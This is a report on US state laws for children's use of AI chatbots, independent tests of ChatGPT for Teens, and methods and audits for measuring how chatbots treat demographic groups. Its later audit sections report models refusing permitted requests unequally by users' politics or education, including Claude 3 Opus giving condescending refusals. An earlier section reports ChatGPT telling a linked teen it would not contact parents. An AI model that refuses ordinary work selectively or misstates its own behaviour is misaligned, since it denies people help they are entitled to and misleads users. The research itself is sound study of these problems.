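An operator that doesn't want to determine ages can instead give every user the protections meant for children. This sounds like a way to avoid age checks altogether, but those protections include default settings that the operator may not change unless it actually knows that the user is an adult. The defaults are strict:

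- The chatbot can't carry memories from one conversation into another, with some exceptions for safety and for users aged 16 and over.
- It can't send push notifications.
- A single session can last no more than an hour.
- A user can spend no more than two hours a day on all the operator's companion chatbots.

Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings for a child. Adults who use a general assistant for work all day would soon want to prove their age, so most large operators will probably choose to check users' ages.

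Operators that admit children must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, flattering the child excessively or discouraging breaks. They can't sell children's personal information and may use it only to provide the service, keep people safe or meet legal obligations. This seems to rule out most training of new models on children's chats.

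The duties begin in stages.

| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The law takes effect, including the choice between determining age and protecting everyone |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments before a release, default settings, crisis protocols, and limits on advertising and the use of data |
| 1 January 2028 | First tests of whether children and parents can find and use the safety features |
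| 1 January 2029 | First independent audits of chatbots already on the market |
| 1 January 2032 | Audits for operators with revenue below $500 million a year |

The January start date confirms that California will have no rule on reminders for minors in the first half of 2027.

After the first audit, operators need another every two years and before releasing a major change that raises the risk to children. They must publish a short summary, but the full report stays confidential even if the attorney general obtains it. The law contains two versions of the audit rules with the same timetable, and the one that applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect.

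The exemption for smaller operators is hard to defend on safety grounds. Companion apps did far worse than the big general assistants in Liao and colleagues' tests, yet a company like Character.AI, judging by its sale price, would almost certainly escape audits until 2032. Young users are no safer with a small company, although the cost of an audit might put one out of business. Smaller operators must still assess the risks themselves, and public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue over some violations.

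### Colorado and New York

Colorado's law covers AI systems open to the public that primarily simulate human conversation, whether or not they can act as companions. New York's law is similarly broad. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reports that the law exempts customer service bots only if they can't respond on other topics.

| | California | Colorado | New York |
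|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in 2026 | 10 September | 29 May | 28 October |
| Starts | January and July 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Duty on age | Determine age, or protect everyone | Estimate every user's age by reasonable or accepted methods | Offer no "unsafe" features until an age check shows that the user is an adult |
| Main approach | Default settings, risk assessments and audits | Duties towards users the operator knows are minors | A ban on twelve categories of features |

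The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) bars operators from rewarding known minors with points for using the chatbot more. It also requires them to take technically feasible steps to prevent sexually explicit content and statements that simulate emotional dependence. Minors can receive the tools for managing privacy and account settings directly, whereas California gives parents control of its defaults.

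New York's law bans chatbots from suggesting to a child that they are real people with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). It also bans them from using flattery or encouraging secrecy. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for a violation, and the public will be able to complain through a website, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

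New York's ban applies to known minors and to users whose age the operator has not checked, so an operator that checks no ages has to treat every user as a child. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, contrasts this with most companion chatbot laws, which protect minors only if the operator knows or has reason to believe that they are minors. Those laws can give operators an incentive not to check ages.

New York limits how chatbot operators check users' ages. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that operators must offer several methods, at least one of which doesn't rely on government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards.

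### The dispute over age checks

Supporters of these laws argue that self-declared ages are unreliable. A child who lies about their age currently gets the adult product, and many of the worst harms involve teenagers. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* presents Adam's Law as necessary to keep children safe as chatbots become more common, and the bill passed with bipartisan support. Jim Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, called New York's law the strongest in the country on children's AI safety.

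The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has long opposed compulsory age checks. It argues that they take away adults' anonymity, create collections of sensitive data that can leak, and shut out people without suitable documents. The argument is especially strong for chatbots, because people ask them about things they would hide from almost everyone and may not ask if they fear being identified.

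The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that usually favours light regulation, has proposed letting parents mark a device as a child's and having apps respond to the mark. Adults would not have to prove their age. The proposal is similar to California's device signal and is probably the least intrusive check for most families. But it protects only children whose parents set up the device properly, and those children may already have the most supervision.

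New York's rules on deletion and identity documents and Persona's seven-day limit address part of the EFF's objection. They reduce what an attacker could steal but can't remove the discomfort of submitting a selfie before discussing a private problem. Predicting age from behaviour avoids the selfie for most people, but the operator has to analyse the habits of every user, most of them adults. Users may notice this less than a request for a document.

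Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". To avoid $25,000 penalties, an operator might make its chatbot cold towards a lonely 15-year-old, which could also do harm.

Operators could avoid some of the dispute by giving every user, without an age check, the protections that would also help adults, such as a good crisis protocol, clear disclosure that the chatbot is a machine, and less flattery. Age checks are easier to justify for features that are acceptable for adults but clearly bad for children, such as sexual roleplay.

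### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, a set of instructions, classifiers and settings that ChatGPT turns on for accounts known or suspected to belong to someone aged 13 to 17. Parents who link their accounts can set hours when the app is unavailable and receive alerts about serious risks.

Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had published its first test scores for users under 18. A score of 1 means that every reply met the company's standards for teenagers.

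| Subject | Previous model (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |

Like OpenAI's other tests, this one used hard cases, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary teenagers see failures. OpenAI also said it found no statistically significant differences from the earlier models. That is odd for eating disorders, because a gap of 0.17 would usually be significant even with about 50 independent conversations per model. Either the test was very small or the statement doesn't apply to every subject.

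These scores came out before the teen product launched. The best independent evidence on the finished product is *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), from the Youth AI Safety Institute, which Common Sense Media runs. The institute's testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, mostly from accounts registered to teenagers. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource.

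| Reply to those 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT generally refused to engage in sexual roleplay or to give methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and clinicians judged much of its crisis advice sound. But after the launch, it gave no resource in about a quarter of the cases that needed one. The share of replies about suicide and self-harm that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. The average crisis reply also rose from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade reading level, and ChatGPT almost stopped asking safety questions, such as whether the teenager felt faint.

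The fall in the third row is about six prompts and could be chance. The fall in hotlines is larger, but the new teen mode may not have caused it. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's models on 6 August, in the middle of the first round of testing, and the Institute accepts that it can't separate the effect of the new models from that of the teen settings. It also didn't measure how often its reviewers agreed. The result after the launch still describes the product teenagers were using, whatever caused the change.

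OpenAI replied that its own larger-scale data showed more hotline resources reaching users under 18 during the period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). OpenAI and the Institute could both be right. For example, if more teenagers discussed a crisis, ChatGPT might have displayed more hotlines in total but named one in a smaller share of its replies. OpenAI could settle this by publishing that share.

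### The missing parental alerts

The Institute also tested how bad a conversation had to get before ChatGPT alerted a parent. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and posed as four invented teenagers in danger from suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and all included explicit disclosures, but no parent received an alert.

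Four alerts did arrive during the Institute's other tests, which ran for weeks. Before the launch, one came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another three days after. The two after the launch arrived within an hour. None gave a parent much to act on, because the later messages did not say when the conversation had taken place, and ChatGPT sent no further alerts when the testers continued with the same subjects.

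OpenAI objected that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and that most of the testing may have finished before then. The Institute said only some of its accounts had been linked for longer than three hours, but it stood by its conclusion that alerts depend on weeks of worrying conversations rather than the severity of one disclosure.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the Institute suggests. The accounts that produced alerts had a long history, but they had also been linked for a long time, so either could explain the difference. Testers could separate the two by linking new accounts, waiting a full day and then making the same disclosures. It would also help to know how many of the accounts had passed the three-hour mark, and by how much.

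But OpenAI's explanation doesn't excuse the product, because the company mentioned the waiting time on its help page only after the Institute's review. Before then, a father who linked his account one evening because he was worried about his daughter would have thought the alerts were already working.

The alerts may at least have become faster. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* mentions a test from November 2025 in which alerts took 24 hours or more. It also quotes a critic, Golin, who wanted to know how many chats OpenAI flags each day and how many people review them. Without these numbers, outsiders can't tell whether an alert is missing because the detector didn't flag the chat or because the chat is still waiting for review.

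The Institute also tested age prediction. Over seven days, its testers sent about 1,000 prompts on puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts never moved into teen mode. The model that writes the replies can read a stated age, while a separate system decides which protections the account gets.

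According to Fried, OpenAI said that a prediction can take up to two weeks and that it deliberately uses several signals. The test therefore ended before the two weeks were up. Until the prediction is ready, OpenAI gives users some extra protections, though weaker ones than teen mode. OpenAI has a reason not to trust a single statement, because an adult might write "I'm 13" as a joke or in a story. But two weeks is a long time for a child, and a user who repeatedly says they are 13 should at least get full teen protections during the wait.

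Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The funding evidently didn't lead to a good rating for ChatGPT. The Institute called it an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests showed that the protections worked.

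### Parents' permission and teenagers' privacy

OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but the Institute found that nothing at sign-up checks for it. Linking a teenager's account to a parent's doesn't solve this, because a teenager can use ChatGPT for Teens without linking and can unlink at any time, although eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* reports that the parent receives a notice. Many parents never set up controls. Before its test, the Institute argued in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that such controls fail most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

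Parental consent works best for young children, who can't weigh the risks themselves. A 17-year-old often can, and has a stronger claim to privacy. Many of the young people who ask chatbots for mental-health advice have told nobody else. Some will stop asking if they expect a parent to find out, and they won't necessarily talk to the parent instead.

OpenAI alerts parents but gives them no access to the conversations. This is a sensible compromise, but it works only if teenagers know about it. In one of the Institute's tests using a 16-year-old's account, ChatGPT said it would not contact the user's parents, even though the account was linked and alerts were on. A teenager might disclose something because of that promise. Adam's Law will require operators to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may hear about signs of danger.

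A parent can also be the danger. One of the Institute's invented teenagers, 14-year-old Amara, lives with an abusive father, and a tester warned in one message that the father would kill the user if ChatGPT contacted him. The Institute counted the missing alerts as a failure for all four characters, but an alert might have made things much worse for Amara. In a credible and imminent crisis, California's law requires the operator either to notify a linked parent, as long as doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child, or to give the child a direct connection to a helpline. Only the helpline would be appropriate for a child like Amara.

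### Character.AI's ban on minors

Operators can avoid most of these problems by excluding children. In 2025, after lawsuits from families, Character.AI barred minors from its main product, open-ended conversations with chatbots. A mother in Florida had sued the company in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, alleging that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his suicide.

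No published study appears to have measured what happened to those users. When the company filed for bankruptcy, 2.1 million accounts were still registered to minors, but we can't tell from that figure how many minors used the service or how many had given a false age to keep their chats. Some teenagers may have gone back to their friends, and others may have moved to an app with weaker guardrails. Losing a companion chatbot overnight could also have hurt those most attached to it.

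Researchers could have studied the ban's effects by comparing users just under 18, who lost their chats, with users just over 18, who kept them. The two groups would have been alike in most other ways, so a difference in sleep, distress or time with friends would probably have come from the ban.

More operators may follow Character.AI in excluding children, because Adam's Law requires much less of operators that exclude them than of those that admit them. An operator that excludes children only has to check ages and publish a description of its method. Whether excluding children protects them depends on the age check. Two-thirds of Americans aged 9 to 17 have already used an AI chatbot, according to the Institute, and a teenager who gets past the check by claiming to be 19 will have the adult version and no parental alerts.

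## Monitoring how a chatbot treats different groups of users

An operator that has sorted its users into adults and minors can compare how well the chatbot serves each group. It rarely knows users' ethnicity, religion, disability or first language, so it needs other ways to find out whether the chatbot serves some of these groups worse. Demographic monitoring is meant to find such gaps, and the operator has to repeat it because a new model or a changed instruction can create new ones.

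### What demographic monitoring measures

Knowing that 55% of a chatbot's users are women doesn't show whether women get worse answers than men. User counts do help an operator interpret complaints, since 40 complaints from deaf users could be many or few depending on how many deaf users there are. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that companies supplying models disclose whom they serve, or at least enough for outside researchers to study the question. It also recommends that companies deploying those models to the public disclose how they personalise replies and test for fairness, because these companies are closer to the users.

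Personalisation can create differences that users want. If a pregnant customer asks a pharmacy chain's chatbot about painkillers, she should get a different answer from other customers, because some painkillers are unsafe in pregnancy. Giving simpler explanations to people with foreign-sounding names would be harder to defend. A reasonable test is whether the request, or something users have said about their needs, explains the difference.

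Much of the research on AI bias concerns people who aren't using the system. Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, had models choose between two candidates for promotions, university places and loans. Most models picked women slightly more often. These choices would affect the candidates, but the user would be the manager or loan officer asking for advice. A model could judge candidates fairly and still give women worse advice about their own careers. OpenAI calls fairness towards the user "first-person fairness".

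An operator can compare groups on several measures, and each has its own trap.

| Measure | Question | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Are answers correct equally often? | Groups may ask questions of different difficulty |
| Refusals | Does the chatbot decline harmless requests equally often? | One group may ask about sensitive subjects more |
| Tone | Are replies equally warm, detailed and easy to read? | Some differences are welcome |
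| Stereotypes | Do suggestions follow assumptions about the group? | People disagree about what is harmful |
| Missed crises | Does the system overlook some groups' distress more? | Missed cases leave no flag to count |
| Complaints | Do some groups report more problems? | People who distrust the company may not complain |

A counterfactual test avoids the first two traps. The operator sends the same request twice, changing only a sign of the user's identity, such as a name, and compares the replies. But the test detects only the effect of that sign. If a chatbot misunderstands people who write in a dialect, changing "Emily" to "Lakisha" above a message in standard English won't reveal the problem. Finding it requires real conversations and some way of knowing each user's group.

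### Four ways to find out who belongs to which group

Asking users about their demographics is the most respectful method and usually the most accurate, but many won't answer. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed safety ratings from 252 paid raters, and 44 raters had not given their race in an optional survey. Ordinary users have even less reason to reply. If the people who feel badly treated are the least willing to give the company personal details, their group will look better served than it is.

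Instead of asking users for their demographic group, an operator can infer it from their names or language. These guesses are often wrong, and the errors are systematic. Many Black Americans have names that are just as common among white Americans, so software that looks for distinctive names identifies only some Black users, who may differ from the rest in age or class. People also change their names when they marry. Language can be misleading too, because a person may write formally to a chatbot but speak quite differently at home.

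Researchers can instead use simulated users, whose demographics they choose. A model can play thousands of these users without exposing anyone's private conversations. But a model asked to write like an elderly immigrant may produce a caricature, and the test then measures how the chatbot treats the caricature. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites research warning that such personas can flatten the differences within a group.

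Paid panels provide real people who have agreed to give their details, but they do online tasks for money, usually with an invented problem, and some of them rush. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 raters and removed 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. A careless rater can look like a person with an unusual opinion, so a strict filter may also remove some honest disagreement.

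With any of these methods, the choice of categories can hide a difference in treatment. *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) tested six models on insurance claims. With full information about the claimant, none treated men and women significantly differently, so a conventional audit would have passed them all. Nearly all the bias involved claimants recorded as non-binary or with no gender specified. When the claimant's name was present, GPT-4o favoured those with no gender specified by $128 to $288. When the name was removed, it favoured non-binary claimants instead. The study tested judgements about third parties rather than users, but an operator that sorts its users only into men and women could miss a difference in the same way.

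### Who decides what is safe?

Comparing failure rates between groups requires a definition of failure, and people from different groups may not agree on one. Aroyo and colleagues built the DICES dataset to measure this disagreement. It contains 350 short conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. After a quality check, 104 raters remained. Each judged the chatbot's last reply in every conversation by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and one "yes" was enough to count the reply as unsafe. Most projects of this kind use only three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to compare groups.

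In one of these conversations, a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they got back. Homan and colleagues report that 36% of white raters and 70% of Black raters called this reply unsafe.

A difference like that can change the reply's label. Suppose an operator asks three people about the reply and goes with the majority. The reply would be labeled "unsafe" about 30% of the time if all three answer like the white raters, and about 78% of the time if they answer like the Black raters. A safety classifier trained on the labels would reproduce the judgments of whichever group supplied most of the raters.

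But this is a single example, with 25 white and 23 Black raters, and a few large gaps would appear by chance among 350 conversations. Homan and colleagues provide better evidence in a wider analysis, which combined the 350 conversations with 990 others, giving about 101,000 judgements. Their statistical model allowed for the same person rating many conversations. They found that race, gender and age mattered in combination, with particularly strong effects among South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous raters reacted more sharply to the severity of a conversation, but there were only ten of them.

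Experts did not settle the matter either, since their label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of the 350 conversations. In most of those cases, the experts rated the conversation "unsafe" and the crowd rated it "safe". The experts write the guidelines for such ratings, so they may have noticed violations that ordinary people missed. The majority vote may also have hidden the objections of a minority who saw a real danger.

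An operator still has to choose one rule for its chatbot, and it can't give every group a veto over every reply. It can publish how each group's raters judged the same replies, and look closely at any reply that most people accept but that the group it concerns finds dangerous. It should also remember that people within a group disagree. For example, almost a third of the Black raters did not call the lynching reply unsafe.

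### OpenAI's first-person fairness test

The largest published attempt at demographic monitoring for a chatbot is *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), in which OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT answers people differently because of their names. ChatGPT can store a user's name across conversations, so it often has the name when the user asks about something unrelated.

One of the paper's examples is a request for simple projects for "ECE", an abbreviation for both early childhood education and electrical and computer engineering. A chatbot that assumes teaching for a woman and engineering for a man is following a stereotype. The method works as follows:

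1. OpenAI takes a real request, after software has removed personal details.
2. The chatbot answers it twice, once for a user with a name more common among women and once for a user with a name more common among men. Everything else stays the same.
3. A second model, GPT-4o, compares the two replies without knowing which name produced which. It judges whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype.
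4. OpenAI counts the pairs that follow a stereotype and subtracts the pairs that reverse it, such as engineering for the woman and teaching for the man.
5. It averages the results over many requests, and human raters judge a sample of public chats to check GPT-4o's verdicts.

The subtraction is necessary because a chatbot seldom gives the same answer twice. Suppose it ignores names and picks a meaning of "ECE" at random. Some pairs will match the stereotype by luck, but about as many will reverse it, so the two cancel out. If 6 pairs in 1,000 follow a stereotype and 5 reverse it, the score is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. A low score therefore means that stereotyped replies don't depend much on the user's name, not that they are rare.

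*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, as later published at a conference, covered six models, 66 kinds of task, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. Averaged over all tasks, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of cases. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did worst, at around 1% in some areas. Stereotypes were most common in open-ended requests with long answers, especially "Write a story". OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that accuracy and overall quality did not differ between groups of names.

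OpenAI also compared models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good replies. In these tests, the biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards, which is evidence that ordinary training can reduce them.

Not every difference was clearly bad. Stories for users with female-sounding names more often had female main characters, which some people would like and others would find presumptuous. GPT-4o also detected occasional differences in tone, detail and complexity of language.

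The results on race are less reliable than those on gender. GPT-4o agreed with the human raters more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes, but less often on racial ones. It also found fewer racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes. This may be because there were fewer, or because GPT-4o is worse at recognising them.

OpenAI lists other limits of the study, which mainly used English text and common US names and treated gender as binary. Many users never give a name, and users can also reveal their demographic group through their spelling, their interests or a mention of their mosque. A test based on names can't detect unfairness that depends on those signs.

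### The scores in 2026

OpenAI made the method part of its standard checks on new models, but now publishes a different version. In each test conversation, the user gives a name and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." The test uses more than 600 requests, chosen because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had often answered them with bias. OpenAI considers them about ten times harder than normal traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the bias in ordinary use.

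| Model | Estimated bias between male and female names (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.00997 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 |

As a percentage, GPT-5.5's score is about 1.1%, more than ten times the rate OpenAI reported in 2024. This difference doesn't show that ChatGPT has become more biased, because the 2024 figure came from a broad range of real requests, while the new one comes from a hard set and a rough division by ten. The scores are suitable only for comparing models on the same test, where OpenAI found no clear difference between GPT-5.5 and the three models before it. The GPT-5.6 system card, from July 2026, describes the same test but gives the scores only in a chart.

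The test uses requests that one older model, GPT-4o-mini, handled poorly. A newer model may have different faults, which this test would miss. GPT-4o still judges the responses, so the test also misses any problems GPT-4o couldn't detect in 2024. The published test covers only gender, although the original study most needed better measurement for race.

Small changes in a test's format can affect the result too. Tang and colleagues gave 13 models questions from two standard fairness tests in 22 layouts, changing only how the answers were listed and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. For one model, GLM 4.7 Flash, the score for bias about physical appearance ranged from almost 0 to 0.122, where 0 is fair and 1 is the maximum. The models' rankings also changed drastically.

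Tang and colleagues conclude that layout accounts for most of the variation in fairness scores, but they compared its effect only with the variation from running the same question five times. The effect of layout could be larger than that variation and still smaller than a real difference between two models. The changes in ranking are more worrying for anyone who wants to choose the fairest model.

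Their alternative is to let two copies of a model discuss a question, tell one copy that it is, say, a Black physician, and count how often each defers to the other. Across 8 million conversations, each model showed patterns that held for different sets of questions. But a debate between two copies of a model over a test question is very different from a person asking for help. The practical lesson for operators is to run a name test with several openings and layouts, and to distrust a gap that appears in only one.

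### How many conversations a comparison needs

In a counterfactual test, the operator can generate as many pairs of replies as it can afford. Live conversations are harder, because failures are rare and some groups are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of conversations needed from each group is about

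*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The gap in the denominator is squared, so the number grows quickly as failures become rarer.

| Failure rates in the two groups | Conversations needed from each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.15% | 78,000 |
| 0.02% and 0.03% | 390,000 |

In each of the first three rows, one group's failure rate is 1.5 times the other's, but detecting that difference takes over a hundred times more data for the rarest failure than for the most common one.

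The last row is realistic. For its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI replayed recent ChatGPT conversations with the new model and forecast that about 0.02% of its replies would break the company's mental-health rules, down from 0.03% for the previous model. At that rate, an operator would need about 390,000 graded conversations from each of two groups to tell whether one received such replies 50% more often than the other.

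If a group makes up 1% of users, an operator would need to draw about 7.8 million conversations at random to find 78,000 from that group. The required sample also grows when it includes several conversations from the same person, because these tend to resemble each other and so provide less information than the same number from different people. With ten conversations per user and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, a requirement of 7,700 conversations rises to about 14,700.

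Wrong labels also make the measured gap smaller. Suppose an operator guesses groups from names, and a fifth of the people assigned to each group belong to the other. True failure rates of 1% and 1.5% will then appear as 1.1% and 1.4%, and detecting the difference will take about 21,500 conversations from each group.

Missed crises are the hardest errors to compare across groups and probably the most important. If a detector misses 10% of crises in one group and 15% in another, the operator needs about 680 real crises from each group to detect the difference. If 0.15% of users are at risk, finding that many requires looking through about 450,000 users per group. The operator can't rely on its own detector for this search, because it needs to count the crises the detector missed.

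A large operator that makes 20 independent comparisons between groups, each at the 5% significance level, has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if its chatbot treats everyone alike. It should decide in advance which comparisons matter most and repeat any worrying result on new conversations. A small operator may have too little data to detect a real gap, so if it finds no significant gap, it should publish the largest one its data can't rule out.

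### The conflict with privacy

Checking whether a chatbot fails gay users more often than others seems to require knowing which users are gay. Some of them have told nobody, and in some countries they could be imprisoned if it became known. A user might reasonably prefer a slightly worse chatbot to being on a list of gay users that could end up for sale, as Character.AI's risk scores did.

The argument for collecting demographic data anyway is that an operator can't fix a gap it doesn't know about, and without the data, a company can avoid finding gaps it would rather not know about. Respecting users' choices about their data can also hide a gap. OpenAI's replay of conversations used only chats from people who allow their data to improve its models, so if one group opts out more than others, the forecast will represent that group poorly.

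Counterfactual tests avoid part of the conflict. OpenAI could replay a request under a made-up name without knowing the user's gender or race. A model read the private chats, and the researchers saw only the overall patterns. But the chats still contained whatever people had confided, and some users would object to any further use of them, even by software.

A sensible operator would start with counterfactual tests, then pay volunteers who agree to give their details, and label real users only for questions it can't answer with the other two methods. The best example is how often the chatbot misses a crisis, since nobody knows how to convincingly simulate the many ways people hint at despair.

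### What European law allows

The GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data cover ethnicity but not gender or age. An operator can therefore compare men with women under the ordinary rules, but needs explicit consent or another special condition to compare ethnic groups.

In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that information can count as sensitive even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly, as the name of someone's partner may reveal their sexual orientation. An operator that infers ethnicity from its users' names is therefore probably handling sensitive data. It can avoid labelling real people by putting invented names on old requests, but it still needs a legal basis for using those requests.

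The AI Act permits some use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, and this permission doesn't depend on consent. As passed in 2024, the Act gave it only to providers of high-risk AI systems, in exceptional cases. "High-risk" covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the permission was little help to providers of most public chatbots. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and to the organisations that deploy them. The Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity, but Parliament and the member states insisted that the use of the data be strictly necessary.

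The main conditions are demanding:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The operator limits reuse of the data, secures it and replaces names with codes where possible.
- Only authorised people have access, and the operator documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The operator deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner.
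- The operator's records explain why it needed sensitive data.

The permission doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias. The GDPR still applies, so the operator must tell users what it is doing with their data. The first condition is also a reason to try invented names and simulated users before using real people's details. An operator that skipped those tests would struggle to argue that labelling its users was strictly necessary.

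The ban on access by other parties protects users from having their data leaked or sold, but it also makes independent audits harder. An outside auditor may have to send its calculations to the operator to run and receive only totals. It would then have to trust that the operator had labelled people correctly.

### Keeping the labels safe

Ordinary engineering can meet many of the legal conditions. The operator can store group labels in a separate database under random codes and have a different team control the key that links the codes to accounts. Software joins the labels to the chatbot's results only while it calculates a total, and readers of the report see only that total. Staff who handle advertising or individual accounts should have no access to the labels.

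Totals can still expose someone if the group is small. Suppose a weekly report shows that 3 of 10 blind users had a conversation flagged for self-harm. The next week, one more blind user joins and the figure becomes 4 of 11. If nothing else has changed, anyone who knows the newcomer can infer that their conversation was flagged. Operators therefore set a minimum group size and publish nothing below it. They can also round the figures or add a little random noise, so that one person's arrival makes no visible difference.

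A minimum group size for reporting excludes the smallest groups, including people with rare disabilities and speakers of minority languages. A chatbot trained mostly on other people's writing may serve these groups worst, but lowering the minimum would put their members at risk of being identified. An operator can instead combine several months of data, or pay members of these groups to test the chatbot and describe what went wrong. Ten careful accounts are too few to establish a failure rate, but if they show that the chatbot misreads a screen-reader user's messages, the operator can fix that without a significance test.

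## What audits by demographic group have found

Outside researchers have run most of the published audits of how chatbots serve different groups. They rarely have access to an operator's logs, so they usually rely on counterfactual tests with invented users. They have found differences between groups, but many of the best-known figures come from models that few people still use.

### The first audits of refusals and accuracy

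For *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, the model then used in the free version of ChatGPT. In each conversation, an invented user introduced themselves and then asked for something the model sometimes refused to provide, such as an explanation of how people cheat on tests.

The clearest results concerned politics. When users asked for a conservative argument or policy, the model refused 76% of the time if they had introduced themselves as liberals and 44% if they had introduced themselves as conservatives. For liberal requests, it refused conservatives 68% of the time and liberals 40%. Refusals also varied with users' favourite American football team. The model tended to treat fans of teams with conservative supporters more like conservatives, and it refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers unusually often.

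When users asked for dangerous or illegal information, the model refused younger, female and Asian-American users more often than others. These results are less certain because each group had only five user introductions, all written by ChatGPT, and refusals of this kind also differed significantly between two sets of introductions for the same race. The gap between men and women could therefore come from the ten introductions used rather than from gender. Some of the age gap may be desirable, since the youngest users were 13 to 17. None of the percentages apply to ordinary use, because the study kept only requests that the model refused for some users and answered for others.

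*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) examined accuracy as well as refusals. The study tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small model Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. The questions included 817 on common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams.

On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the prompt included a biography of a user with little education or a non-native English speaker than when it included no biography. The drops were smaller on the science questions, and GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not significant there. Users who were both less educated and non-native speakers got the least accurate answers. Only Claude refused these users more often.

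| Model | Refusals with no biography | Refusals for less educated, non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | Almost 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

The researchers read Claude's refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of them. In one, Claude declined because the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It often answered the same questions correctly for other users.

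A user's country mattered less consistently. Claude did worse for well-educated users from Iran, but GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no significant differences among well-educated users from Iran, China and the United States.

People seldom give a biography before asking a science question, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept that the biographies they generated were caricatures that may have exaggerated the effects. The models are also old. Claude 3 Opus had been out for about two years when MIT News publicised the results in February 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how Claude behaves now.

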